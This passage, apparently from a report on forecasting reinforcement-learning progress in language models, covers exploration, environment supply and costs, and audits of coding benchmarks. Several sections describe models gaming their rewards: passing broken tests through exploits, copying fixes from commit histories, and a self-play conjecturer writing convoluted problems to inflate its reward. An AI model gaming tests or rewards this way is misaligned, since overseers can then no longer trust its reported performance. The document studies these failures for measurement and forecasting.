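Yue and colleagues also checked whether lower entropy explained the narrowing. They sampled from the RL-trained model more randomly, until its entropy matched the base model's. It then solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base model's lead either. The researchers manually checked the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school maths problems it solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

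Even if the base model sets the limit, RL may be far from reaching it. Across six algorithms, the RL-trained models' pass@1 was 43 to 44 points below the base model's pass@256. RL could therefore close much of the gap by making occasional successes reliable, without finding any new solutions.

ProRL reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that prolonged RL can broaden the range of problems a model solves.

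Shen and colleagues could look more closely at chess, where they estimated the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the policy already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often promoted a correct move from below 5% into the policy's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the policy already preferred while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These effects partly cancel out, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. The 5% threshold is fairly high, though. A move with a probability of 5% has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so RL needed little luck to find some of the promoted moves.

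Cheng and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that pass@1024 fell on many maths tasks after RL on maths. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, however, Qwen3-14B's pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0% and its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%, although the training contained no such puzzles. Adding coding tasks to the maths training reversed the direction of the change in coverage on a set of competitive programming problems.

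They also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers from each model per question. RL reduced the average number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster binary search. This is weak evidence that the methods were new, because a method that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

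Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that coverage can grow or shrink without any new strategies. Pass@1024 depends heavily on problems that a model solves about once in 1,000 attempts, so it rises when those successes become more frequent and falls when they are suppressed.

Forecasts of slack depend less on whether a solution is new than on whether the policy samples it often enough to learn from it. No sharp line separates rare solutions from absent ones. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 23% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. The evidence suggests that RL can make rare successes common but can also make the policy lose others. The policy can still improve on tasks it never solves in training if other tasks teach the necessary skills, as may have happened with BoxNet.

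### More rollouts or more updates

A developer can pay for exploration by making more attempts at each problem, but with a fixed budget this leaves fewer weight updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues studied the trade-off in experiments that took about 120,000 hours on H200 chips. They write the total number of rollouts as

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of problems per batch, n the rollouts per problem and M the number of updates.

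The best number of rollouts per problem, n, rose with the total compute budget and then levelled off. On problems that the model initially solved in 30–60% of attempts, it levelled off at 512, and going up to 2,048 brought no further gain. On problems that the model solved in at most 6.25% of attempts, it levelled off earlier. These harder problems called for fewer rollouts because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model still couldn't solve. The compute was better used for more frequent updates on the problems where the model had some success.

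Extra rollouts mainly helped the model get all four of four attempts right on the easy problems and at least one right on the hard ones. On problems that the model had failed 128 times out of 128, larger groups improved coverage but lowered the average reward.

Larger groups aren't automatically better at finding solutions. In the 50-step example, with a 90% chance of success at each step, 512 attempts produce 2.6 successes on average, whether the developer makes them in one group or in 32 groups of 16. Cheng, Xie and colleagues think larger groups help because problems interfere with each other. An update that improves the policy on one problem can make it worse on another, and more rollouts per problem spread progress more evenly across problems.

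The gains were moderate. Varying n changed the score by 9.2% on the easy problems and 3.1% on the hard ones. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that going from 8 to 32 rollouts improved pass@k only slightly. The best n also depended on the model and the number of training problems, so a developer can't assume 512 will be best.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, measured the split in FLOP, including the compute used for grading. With simple rule-based rewards, the best runs used about 72% of the compute for updates. With a process reward model, a second model that scores the reasoning step by step, the share fell to about 44%, largely because the grader used part of the budget.

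These percentages are poor guides for a frontier developer. Wilhelm and Kao used small models, trained only a small set of added weights, and made two attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, two attempts will include a success only about 1% of the time, so their setup could hardly test exploration on hard tasks. The best accuracy under each type of reward ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 test problems, a difference within sampling error. They also don't claim a general rule.

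### Entering exploration in a forecast

The gain from better exploration is best modeled as a possible rise in the ceiling of the fitted learning curve, with a range and a reason for each part of the range. Modeling it as a steady yearly gain would hide the plateaus and jumps.

For the coding policy, 50 sound tasks lie above the ceiling of 650. If KL-Cov's gains of 2.0 and 6.4 percentage points carried over directly, they would add 20 to 64 passes, but only 50 sound tasks remain. It seems safer to convert the gains into shares of failures removed, about 3% and 12%, which would add only 2 to 6 passes on those 50 tasks. If the developer already uses a remedy like KL-Cov, the ceiling of 650 includes its effect and the forecaster should add nothing.

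A direct test would tell the forecaster more. Suppose the developer runs the policy 256 times on each of the 50 tasks and it honestly solves 30 of them at least once. Making all 30 reliable would raise the ceiling to 680. The other 20 aren't necessarily hopeless, since a task with 50 steps at 90% per step would go unsolved in 256 attempts 27% of the time. But reaching 690 would require at least 10 of them. A forecast might then look like this, with probabilities that are a matter of judgement:

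| Ceiling | Reason | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 650–656 | Exploration improves little, or only through better control of entropy | 55% |
| 657–680 | RL makes many of the occasional successes reliable | 35% |
| 681–700 | A shared skill improves and brings unsolved tasks within reach | 10% |

On these numbers, better exploration alone gives the policy less than a 10% chance of ever reaching 690 honest passes. The probability in the last row should be higher if the policy fails the unsolved tasks for the same reason, such as losing track of a long job, and lower if it fails each one for a different reason.

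Passes on the 300 broken tasks could also rise, because a policy that explores more is more likely to find a way to exploit a faulty test. If one trick works on most of the broken tasks, the score on the objective as written could jump by a few hundred passes while the honest score stays the same.

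## Estimating the supply of training environments

Exploration can only improve a policy on the tasks its developer has. New tasks may raise the best performance a training recipe can reach, and a developer that runs out of suitable ones will gain little from extra compute. Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck for this reason. The shortage varies widely by domain. Developers have hundreds of thousands of coding tasks and can generate some kinds for about a dollar each, but nobody knows how to build a realistic environment for winning an election.

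### Building a coding environment

For coding, developers can take an environment's starting files, its tasks and the tests that score them from the history of open-source projects.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team automated the process. A language model takes a pull request that fixed a bug and added tests, and separates the tests from the fix. An AI agent then installs whatever the project needs and writes a script that checks whether the bug is gone. The agent can switch the code between its broken and repaired versions, and the script has to fail on the broken one and succeed on the repaired one. If it doesn't, the agent tries again. These retries raised the success rate on a held-out set from 82.6% to 94%.

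A script can pass this check without running any code, such as by searching the source file for the text of the fix. A detector rejects these scripts because they would later reward a model for code that looks right but doesn't work. On 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that told the two versions apart 85.0% of the time, but the script also satisfied the detector only 77.8% of the time.

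Most pull requests never become environments. The Qwen team began with 33.3 million pull requests, filtered them to about 1 million, and ended up with 807,693 environments, about 2.4% of the original number. Old software is also hard to get running. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Kwai, says that adding templates and a library of earlier successes raised the share of builds that succeeded from 16.5% to 57.2%.

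### Building an office-software environment

Office software takes more human labour. For a copy of Excel, the starting state might be a table of raw sales data and the task to create a pivot table of revenue by region. Engineers first have to build the copy. Kourabi and Patel report that suppliers hire overseas developers to copy websites, and that specialists such as accountants and doctors design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the rewards. The supplier then has to check that a model can't earn the reward without doing the work. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes many iterations.

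According to their interviewees and Kourabi and Patel, a simple website clone costs about $20,000, a high-quality copy of Slack about $300,000, and each task usually $200 to $2,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. A single clone can support hundreds of tasks, so the total cost per task depends on how much a developer reuses it. If tasks cost $1,000 each, the total cost per task with a $300,000 clone is $2,000 for 300 tasks and $11,000 for 30.

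Some teams skip the clone and generate only the documents. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing a supplier of shipping cartons. The system works backwards from the recommendation. Comparing suppliers requires demand forecasts and price quotations, so the system puts these in a PDF and leaves the calculation to the model. Another model then attempts the task and reports anything that makes it impossible, such as a missing freight charge of $0.15 per carton. A repair step adds the charge without working out the answer. Zeng and colleagues used the finished tasks for supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's work, so they didn't need a scorer reliable enough for RL.

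### How many tasks developers have and need

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish counts of their training tasks. The best figures come from research teams and from Chinese developers' reports, including *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *Agent-World* (2026), which ByteDance researchers co-wrote.

| Source | Kind of work | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Coding | 24,667 tasks |
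| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Web search | 50,275 tasks |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | General tool use | 1,827 environments |
| *GLM-5* | Coding | over 10,000 environments |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Coding | over 100,000 environments |
| Chen and colleagues | Coding | 807,693 environments |
| *Agent-World* | General tool use | 1,978 environments |
| Zeng and colleagues | Office work | 112,686 tasks |

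These counts overstate the useful supply, because a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. If a developer has 100,000 tasks, and its model never passes 20,000 of them and passes 50,000 others over 70% of the time, only 30,000 are useful. The supply shrinks as the model improves, although the model also starts to pass some tasks it used to always fail.

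Estimates of how much the leading laboratories spend on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year and that this might grow three- to fivefold into 2026. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and a $50 million budget that grew fourfold would buy 200,000. Even $1 billion a year is small next to Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

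Demand is growing, at least by suppliers' accounts. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a Scale AI executive says that RL rose from probably less than a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in six months.

How many tasks a developer needs depends on how much compute each one absorbs. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

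64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task in each training run.

If a task is used five times over its lifetime, the compute totals $2,400. Mechanize concluded that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, since a cheap, poor task wastes expensive compute. The reasoning seems sound, but Mechanize sells environments. It also used the retail price of tokens, which is probably well above what a laboratory pays to generate them, and the prices Barber and Denain heard later were mostly lower than the forecast.

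At $480 per pass through a task, a $500 million training run covers about a million passes. If the developer uses each task five times, it needs about 210,000 tasks. If tokens were half the price, it would need twice as many. Longer tasks reduce the number needed, because each attempt uses more compute. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that attempts were getting five times longer each year. At constant token prices, that growth would outpace a fourfold annual increase in RL budgets.

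On these numbers, the leading developers probably have enough coding tasks. They are more likely to lack long, realistic tasks with reliable scorers, especially outside coding. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up was the biggest bottleneck. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an acute scarcity of office tasks, because real office work is proprietary and human demonstrations don't scale across hundreds of occupations.

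### What generated environments add

Generating tasks automatically can make them much cheaper. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports spending $113.66 to produce 105 accepted command-line tasks, or about $1.08 each, not counting evaluation. The tasks had a median length of 45 turns, compared with 5 to 9 for existing synthetic sets.

Models generally improve after training on generated environments, including a small model that learned to edit spreadsheets in *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026).

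| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, RL | Bug fixing in several languages | about 32% | 42.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, imitation of successful attempts | SWE-bench Verified | 50.3% | over 61% |
| *Spreadsheet-RL*, RL | Spreadsheet tasks | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues, imitation of a stronger model | Professional work | 879 Elo | 1565 Elo |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, a 686-point lead means judges would prefer the trained model's work about 98% of the time. But much of the gain depended on which teacher's work the model imitated. Zeng and colleagues found that a stronger teacher added 235 points on the same tasks, while better planning and repair of the tasks added 81.

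These before-and-after results don't separate the effect of more environments from that of more training. *Agent World Model* (2026) comes closer by varying the number of environments. RL on 10 synthetic environments made the model much worse, probably because it overfitted. Training on 100 brought substantial gains, and training on 526 brought more. Variety seems to matter a lot when there are few environments, but we can't assume that adding another thousand would help as much as the first hundred did.

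*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues for more environments but also sets out the objections. Developers might gain more by making existing environments valid and reproducible, and a model trained on synthetic suites may learn their quirks. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to gains on independently built tests than to gains on tasks from the generator used for training.

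### Verifiable and grindable

Coding tasks are plentiful and also easy to copy. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a field must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can work on a thousand copies of a repository, but they can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would block them.

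Patel's test case is computer use, where a model operates software by clicking and typing. It's often easy to check whether an order went through, yet he thinks progress has been much slower than in coding. He concedes that there are other likely reasons, such as the smaller amount of high-quality visual data in pretraining and how quickly video fills up a model's context.

There is good evidence that the obstacle exists. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity over its shopping tool. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) also supports the idea that replayable copies help. Performance improved steadily as the number of automatically built training environments rose from 240 to 969, though the test apps were synthetic too.

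The cost of clones can hardly be the whole explanation. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies at about $20,000 each. Even 500 would cost only $10 million, a tiny fraction of its compute budget. Quality may be the bigger obstacle. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many clones are buggy and useless. Models also don't always need a huge number of tasks. *Orchard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter computer-use model that trained on 400 demonstrations and 2,200 tasks. It scored 74.1% on WebVoyager and 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, two web-navigation tests. However, the demonstrations came from another model, so this result doesn't show how much practice it takes to learn the skill from scratch.

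Developers therefore seem able to make computer use grindable with enough engineering. Patel expects a lot of progress once AI systems can build accurate clones on their own.

Training environments are harder to supply for laboratory science. Kourabi and Patel note that one biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts at a single task cost $32,000. And if each weight update needs the results of a three-day experiment, 1,000 updates take more than eight years, however many experiments run at once. Simulators and rewards for intermediate steps could shorten the wait, but then the model optimizes another proxy.

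Founding a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign is even harder to turn into a training environment, because the result may take months or years and nobody can reset the situation and try again. Slack will probably close first in mathematics and code, later in office software, and much later in experimental science. Elections may have no training objective at all, and so no slack in the strict sense, even if the model is far from doing what people want. Developers are betting that skills learned in other environments will transfer to these tasks. Patel considers this an open question, and the Scale AI executive whom Kantrowitz interviewed saw some generalization but also "fundamental limitations".

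### What the audits of coding tests found

Even in code, a large stock of tasks is much less useful if the scorers are wrong. OpenAI audited two prominent coding benchmarks in 2026 and withdrew its support for both.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited set, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

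The benchmark has 500 problems, so the 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of it. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, or lower if the unaudited problems had similar flaws. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so the room for improvement might have been less than three points rather than the apparent 19.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes, which explained a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't mention. All the frontier models OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions, so high scores partly reflected memory.

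OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and later audited it as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall. Some tasks had overly strict tests or poor instructions. Others had tests that covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which human reviewers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

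Frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is 587 passes. If about 219 tasks are broken, only 512 are sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of those passes may have been legitimate, since a complete fix also passes a weak test, but others may not have been. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

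Similar flaws would do more damage in training. If a test rejects every correct solution, a group of 16 honest attempts only wastes compute. But if one attempt passes by exploiting the test, the update reinforces only the exploit. Its advantage under DeepSeek's formula is about +3.9, more than twice the advantage of each pass when 4 of 16 attempts succeed.

We can't estimate from the audits what share of private training tasks is broken, because OpenAI examined public test sets, and in SWE-bench Verified it chose problems that a strong model often failed. Laboratories may check the tasks they buy more carefully, but they may also train on automatically generated tasks that nobody has read. The Qwen team used much the same raw material as the public benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues admit that some of their tests don't match the task descriptions. Their automatic quality judge agreed with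 human labels only 79% of the time.

Dropping tasks that no attempt ever passes would remove many of the overly strict tests but leave the weak ones, which models do pass. After that filter, a training set could easily have fewer impossible tasks than SWE-bench Pro and a larger share of exploitable ones. Developers can also remove opportunities to cheat. Kwai deletes the project history from its environments and discards or downweights passing attempts that rely on shortcuts.

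### New environments close some gaps and open others

Practice in one environment can improve performance elsewhere. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 synthetic problems from four coding environments. The model did better on maths tests outside the training data, and had a higher pass@10 on coding, than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems.

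But every new environment also adds tasks that the model does badly. Suppose the hypothetical coding policy trains only on the 700 sound tasks and passes 630, so its slack is 10 percentage points. The developer then adds 300 office tasks, of which the policy passes 60. The policy hasn't changed, but it now passes 690 of 1,000 tasks and its slack is 31 points. After a year of training, it passes 640 coding tasks and 180 office tasks. It has improved at both, but its slack is 18 points, still above the original 10. Deliberately making tasks harder also increases slack.

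A forecaster should therefore count the old tasks and the new ones separately. For the old coding tasks, the RL experiment by Chen and colleagues is a rough guide. It raised the success rate from 32% to 42%, which removed about 15% of the failures. If new environments did the same for the 50 sound tasks above the policy's ceiling, the ceiling would rise from 650 to about 657. The gain could well be smaller, since the policy has presumably trained on many similar tasks already and Chen and colleagues' figure includes the ordinary benefits of RL. It could be larger if the new environments teach a skill that many of the 50 tasks require.

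## Weighing the case that the gap will persist

Adding 300 office tasks to the hypothetical coding policy's training raised its slack from 10 points to 31 without making it worse at anything, and a developer could make a similar addition every year. People who expect the gap to persist think developers will have to make such additions. A model learns from a task only while it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so developers have a continuing reason to replace mastered tasks with harder ones. The pass rate in training would then stay near some middling value as long as developers could find harder tasks, even as the models kept improving.

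The argument that the gap will persist seems largely right about the tasks a developer is training on at any given moment. It is much weaker as a forecast for a fixed set of tasks, and a persistent gap is less reassuring than it might seem.

### Why developers drop solved tasks

If the model makes G attempts at a task with a pass rate of p, the chance that they all pass or all fail, and so produce no update, is

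p^G + (1 − p)^G

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this formula and also shows that when k of the G attempts pass, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. With 16 attempts, that factor is 0.5 when 8 pass, 0.24 when 15 pass and zero when all 16 pass.

A developer can keep sampling until a task has produced at least one pass and one failure, but this can take many attempts. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), it takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the probability that an attempt passes.

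| Pass rate | Groups of 16 with no signal | Average attempts until results are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 3 |
| 90% | 19% | 10 |
| 99% | 85% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1,000 |

The formulas are symmetric, so a task with a pass rate of 1% is as wasteful as one with a pass rate of 99%.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a small model on 190 maths problems that it had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The reward signal vanished, and the updates came mostly from a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version.

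Many training recipes therefore filter their tasks. Khatri and colleagues retire problems at a pass rate of 90% and leave a problem out of any update in which all its attempts get the same result. Each rule raised the estimated ceiling when they tested it by itself. *ReNCE* (2026) removes problems with pass rates above 80% and trains only on those that the model currently fails at least half the time. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) kept only problems that the original model solved at least once in 32 attempts but no more than 12.5% of the time. This selection alone meant that training began with a slack of at least 87.5 points.

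Filtering doesn't always improve results. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 70.6% with filtering and 71.2% without it. It is also easy to misjudge which tasks are hopeless. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 problems on which a model improved slowly, and every one contributed to at least some updates over five training runs.

Filtering tasks also changes the training objective, a point *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) makes about task selection in general. Slack on the tasks currently in training therefore can't replace a score on a fixed set of tasks.

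### Tasks that models write for themselves

Developers can also automate the search for harder tasks. Some curricula favour tasks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate, so they most favour tasks the model solves half the time. In self-play, a model both writes and solves new tasks. The system in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) keeps a problem only if between one and seven of eight attempts succeed, so the pass rate on the problems it keeps can't reach 100% however good the model becomes.

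In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write entire environments as computer programs, each with a hint. The model then attempted each environment with and without the hint, and its reward for designing the environment was the difference between the two scores. The model earns nothing for an environment that is too easy, because it succeeds without the hint, or for one that is impossible, because the hint doesn't help. The reward therefore favours environments just beyond what the model can already do.

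With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the strongest fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight held-out benchmarks. Its environments also became more complex during training. This is good evidence that tasks that change with the model can teach it things that fixed tasks don't, although the runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

Longer runs have been less encouraging. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. One copy of the model, the "conjecturer", wrote a related but easier problem for each unsolved theorem. A second copy, the "solver", attempted each problem eight times, and the conjecturer received the highest reward for problems that were hard but not impossible. A third copy, the "guide",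 judged whether the new problem was relevant and clearly stated.

When the researchers removed the guide, the conjecturer learned to exploit its reward. It wrote long, convoluted statements, more than 80% of which ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The solver got more usable practice problems but proved fewer of the target theorems. In another version, the conjecturer had neither the guide nor the unsolved theorems to work from. Its problems were hard for the solver, but practising on them improved the solver no more than ordinary RL did.

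Tasks can get harder without making a model better at anything useful. A constant pass rate on self-generated tasks would look the same whether the solver was improving at mathematics or just getting used to strange problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual method of choosing tasks with a middling success rate, because that rate doesn't show how much a task would help the solver.

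Bailey and colleagues also estimated a ceiling for the share of the 3,323 theorems that the solver had proved at least once. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% for the full method, about 7 points higher than for ordinary RL. Even though the practice problems kept changing, the score on the fixed set was heading for a plateau with about a third of the theorems unproved.

Other self-play systems have stalled much sooner. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A variant with more diverse tasks was still improving and reached 52.6. In *Tool-R0* (2026), smaller models usually peaked around the third round, while a larger one kept improving through all five. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research suggesting that self-play collapses unless developers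 control what enters the training set and tie the reward to something real.

Developers can plausibly use automatic curricula to keep making tasks harder for some time, but keeping the new tasks useful takes work. They are most likely to succeed in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer.

### A model of skill and difficulty

A simple model separates what the developer chooses from what the policy achieves. Let θ be the policy's skill and δ the difficulty of a task, measured on the same scale. The pass rate is

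p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

so it is 50% when skill equals difficulty. One unit on this scale is one unit of log-odds. Suppose skill starts equal to difficulty and rises by 2 units a year. The pass rate then depends entirely on what the developer does to the tasks:

| Yearly rise in difficulty | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed tasks) | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
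| 1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 27% | 18% |

The policy is equally skilled in every row. After two years, slack has almost disappeared on the original tasks but is still 50 points on the current ones, so forecasters could correctly report either result. In the last row, the pass rate falls throughout even though the policy improves as fast as in the other rows.

Developers add and remove individual tasks rather than raising the difficulty of every task together, which makes the average pass rate even less informative. Suppose a task enters training when the policy passes it 10% of the time and leaves at 90%, with new tasks arriving at a steady rate. For each task, skill minus difficulty (θ − δ) rises from −2.2 to +2.2, which takes 2.2 years if skill rises by 2 units a year. The average pass rate is 50%. If skill rises twice as fast, tasks leave after 1.1 years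 and the developer needs twice as many new tasks a year, but the average is still 50%.

In this model, the entry and exit rules alone determine the average pass rate. If tasks enter at 2% and leave at 70%, which is roughly what Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended, the average is 25%. A developer could therefore report a training pass rate of 25% in both 2026 and 2028, and outsiders would learn almost nothing about how much the policy had improved.

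The arrangement lasts only while new tasks keep coming. A developer with 100,000 tasks in use would need about 45,000 replacements a year in the slower case, each hard enough and with a reliable grader. If the supply ran out, the policy would move to the top row of the table and the remaining tasks would saturate.

A model with only one skill and one difficulty is too simple. A policy can be excellent at algebra and poor at geometry, and honest work may fail a broken test at every difficulty level. The model is useful mainly for showing that a stable pass rate is compatible with any rate of progress, including none, because skill and difficulty could both be constant.

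### Tests that saturate and get replaced

Outsiders can't see developers' training tasks, so public tests are the closest available evidence. Some have saturated quickly. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

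ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with context-management features that OpenAI designed, so the remaining gap depended heavily on the software around the model.

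In log-odds, the best score rose by 6.6 units in 14 months on Tier 4 and by 5.8 units in about half a year on ARC-AGI-3. These figures are rough because Epoch AI corrected and shortened its problem set between measurements. They also understate the gain in skill if a test's problems vary widely in difficulty. But they suggest that 2 units a year may be slow for a frontier developer, at least on tasks that attract attention.

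Although the gap on each particular test has closed, there has been a gap on the current hard test for years because new tests keep being introduced. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series, but 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Newer sets such as OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and FrontierMath Erdős also began with low scores.

However, people choose test tasks and training tasks for different reasons. Test designers look for problems that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Developers look for training tasks that their model sometimes passes, so a new test that models almost never pass can be a good benchmark but a poor training set. Test turnover shows that people could still find harder tasks in 2026, but it doesn't show how hard developers were making their training tasks.

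### Chess endgames with known answers

Board games allow a cleaner check, because their rules don't get harder as programs improve. But according to slides from the University of Alberta (2024), nobody can generally measure how close a program is to perfect play in chess or Go, because the openings and middle games are too complicated. Some endgames are exceptions. For chess positions with up to seven pieces, databases called tablebases list the result of perfect play and the moves that achieve it, so the slack can be measured exactly.

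Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself. They compared a network from very early in training with a strong one, and let each play either directly or after a search of 400 simulations per move. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their results for six types of four-piece endgame gives the following totals for 20.6 million positions:

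| Network | Search | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 2,061,880 | 10% |
| Weak | 400 simulations | 171,936 | 0.8% |
| Strong | None | 47,581 | 0.2% |
| Strong | 400 simulations | 714 | 0.0035% |

Training and search together cut the error rate from one position in 10 to one in 29,000. In three-piece endgames, the strong network with search made no mistakes. This is saturation on a fixed objective, and it happened even though the program had trained on whole games of chess, not just endgames.

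The remaining mistakes were more frequent in rare positions. In queen-versus-rook endgames, draws made up only 3.4% of the tested positions, and the strong network without search erred in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of winning positions. An average score can therefore be close to its maximum while the policy still has a sizeable gap on rare cases.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested two leading engines on a harder selection that included five-piece endgames. Without search, each engine's network made mistakes in about 1–2% of positions overall, and in 3–8% of those with a bishop and knight against a pawn. Some errors were surprisingly basic. Stockfish rarely failed to win with a queen and rook against a lone pawn, but 87% of its failures came in positions where the pawn was under attack, a chance that human players usually take. Both engines made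 far fewer mistakes in the four cases where the researchers added a small search.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Self-play in Go is a clear example of an objective that gets harder as the policy improves. A player that faces a copy of itself wins half its games, whether it is a beginner or a champion. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used two versions of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with ratings of about 7,100 and 13,500 Elo points. Each would score 50% against itself, so that score would not show the difference in their strength or how far the better one is from perfect play.

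Husna and Müller measured that distance on endgame puzzles for which they had an exact solver. On 22 classic problems, the stronger network picked a winning move 58% of the time by itself and 74% with a small search. Larger searches improved the results at first but then made them worse, and KataGo never solved some of the problems. It did much better on positions from perfectly played games, which tended to be easier. Starting from winning positions of this kind, it beat the solver in 90.8% of games.

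People had overestimated game programs before. Husna and Müller recall that when researchers solved awari, a traditional African board game, they found that two leading programs assumed to be almost perfect had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. The best known policy can be a poor approximation of the best possible one, even after it has beaten every available opponent.

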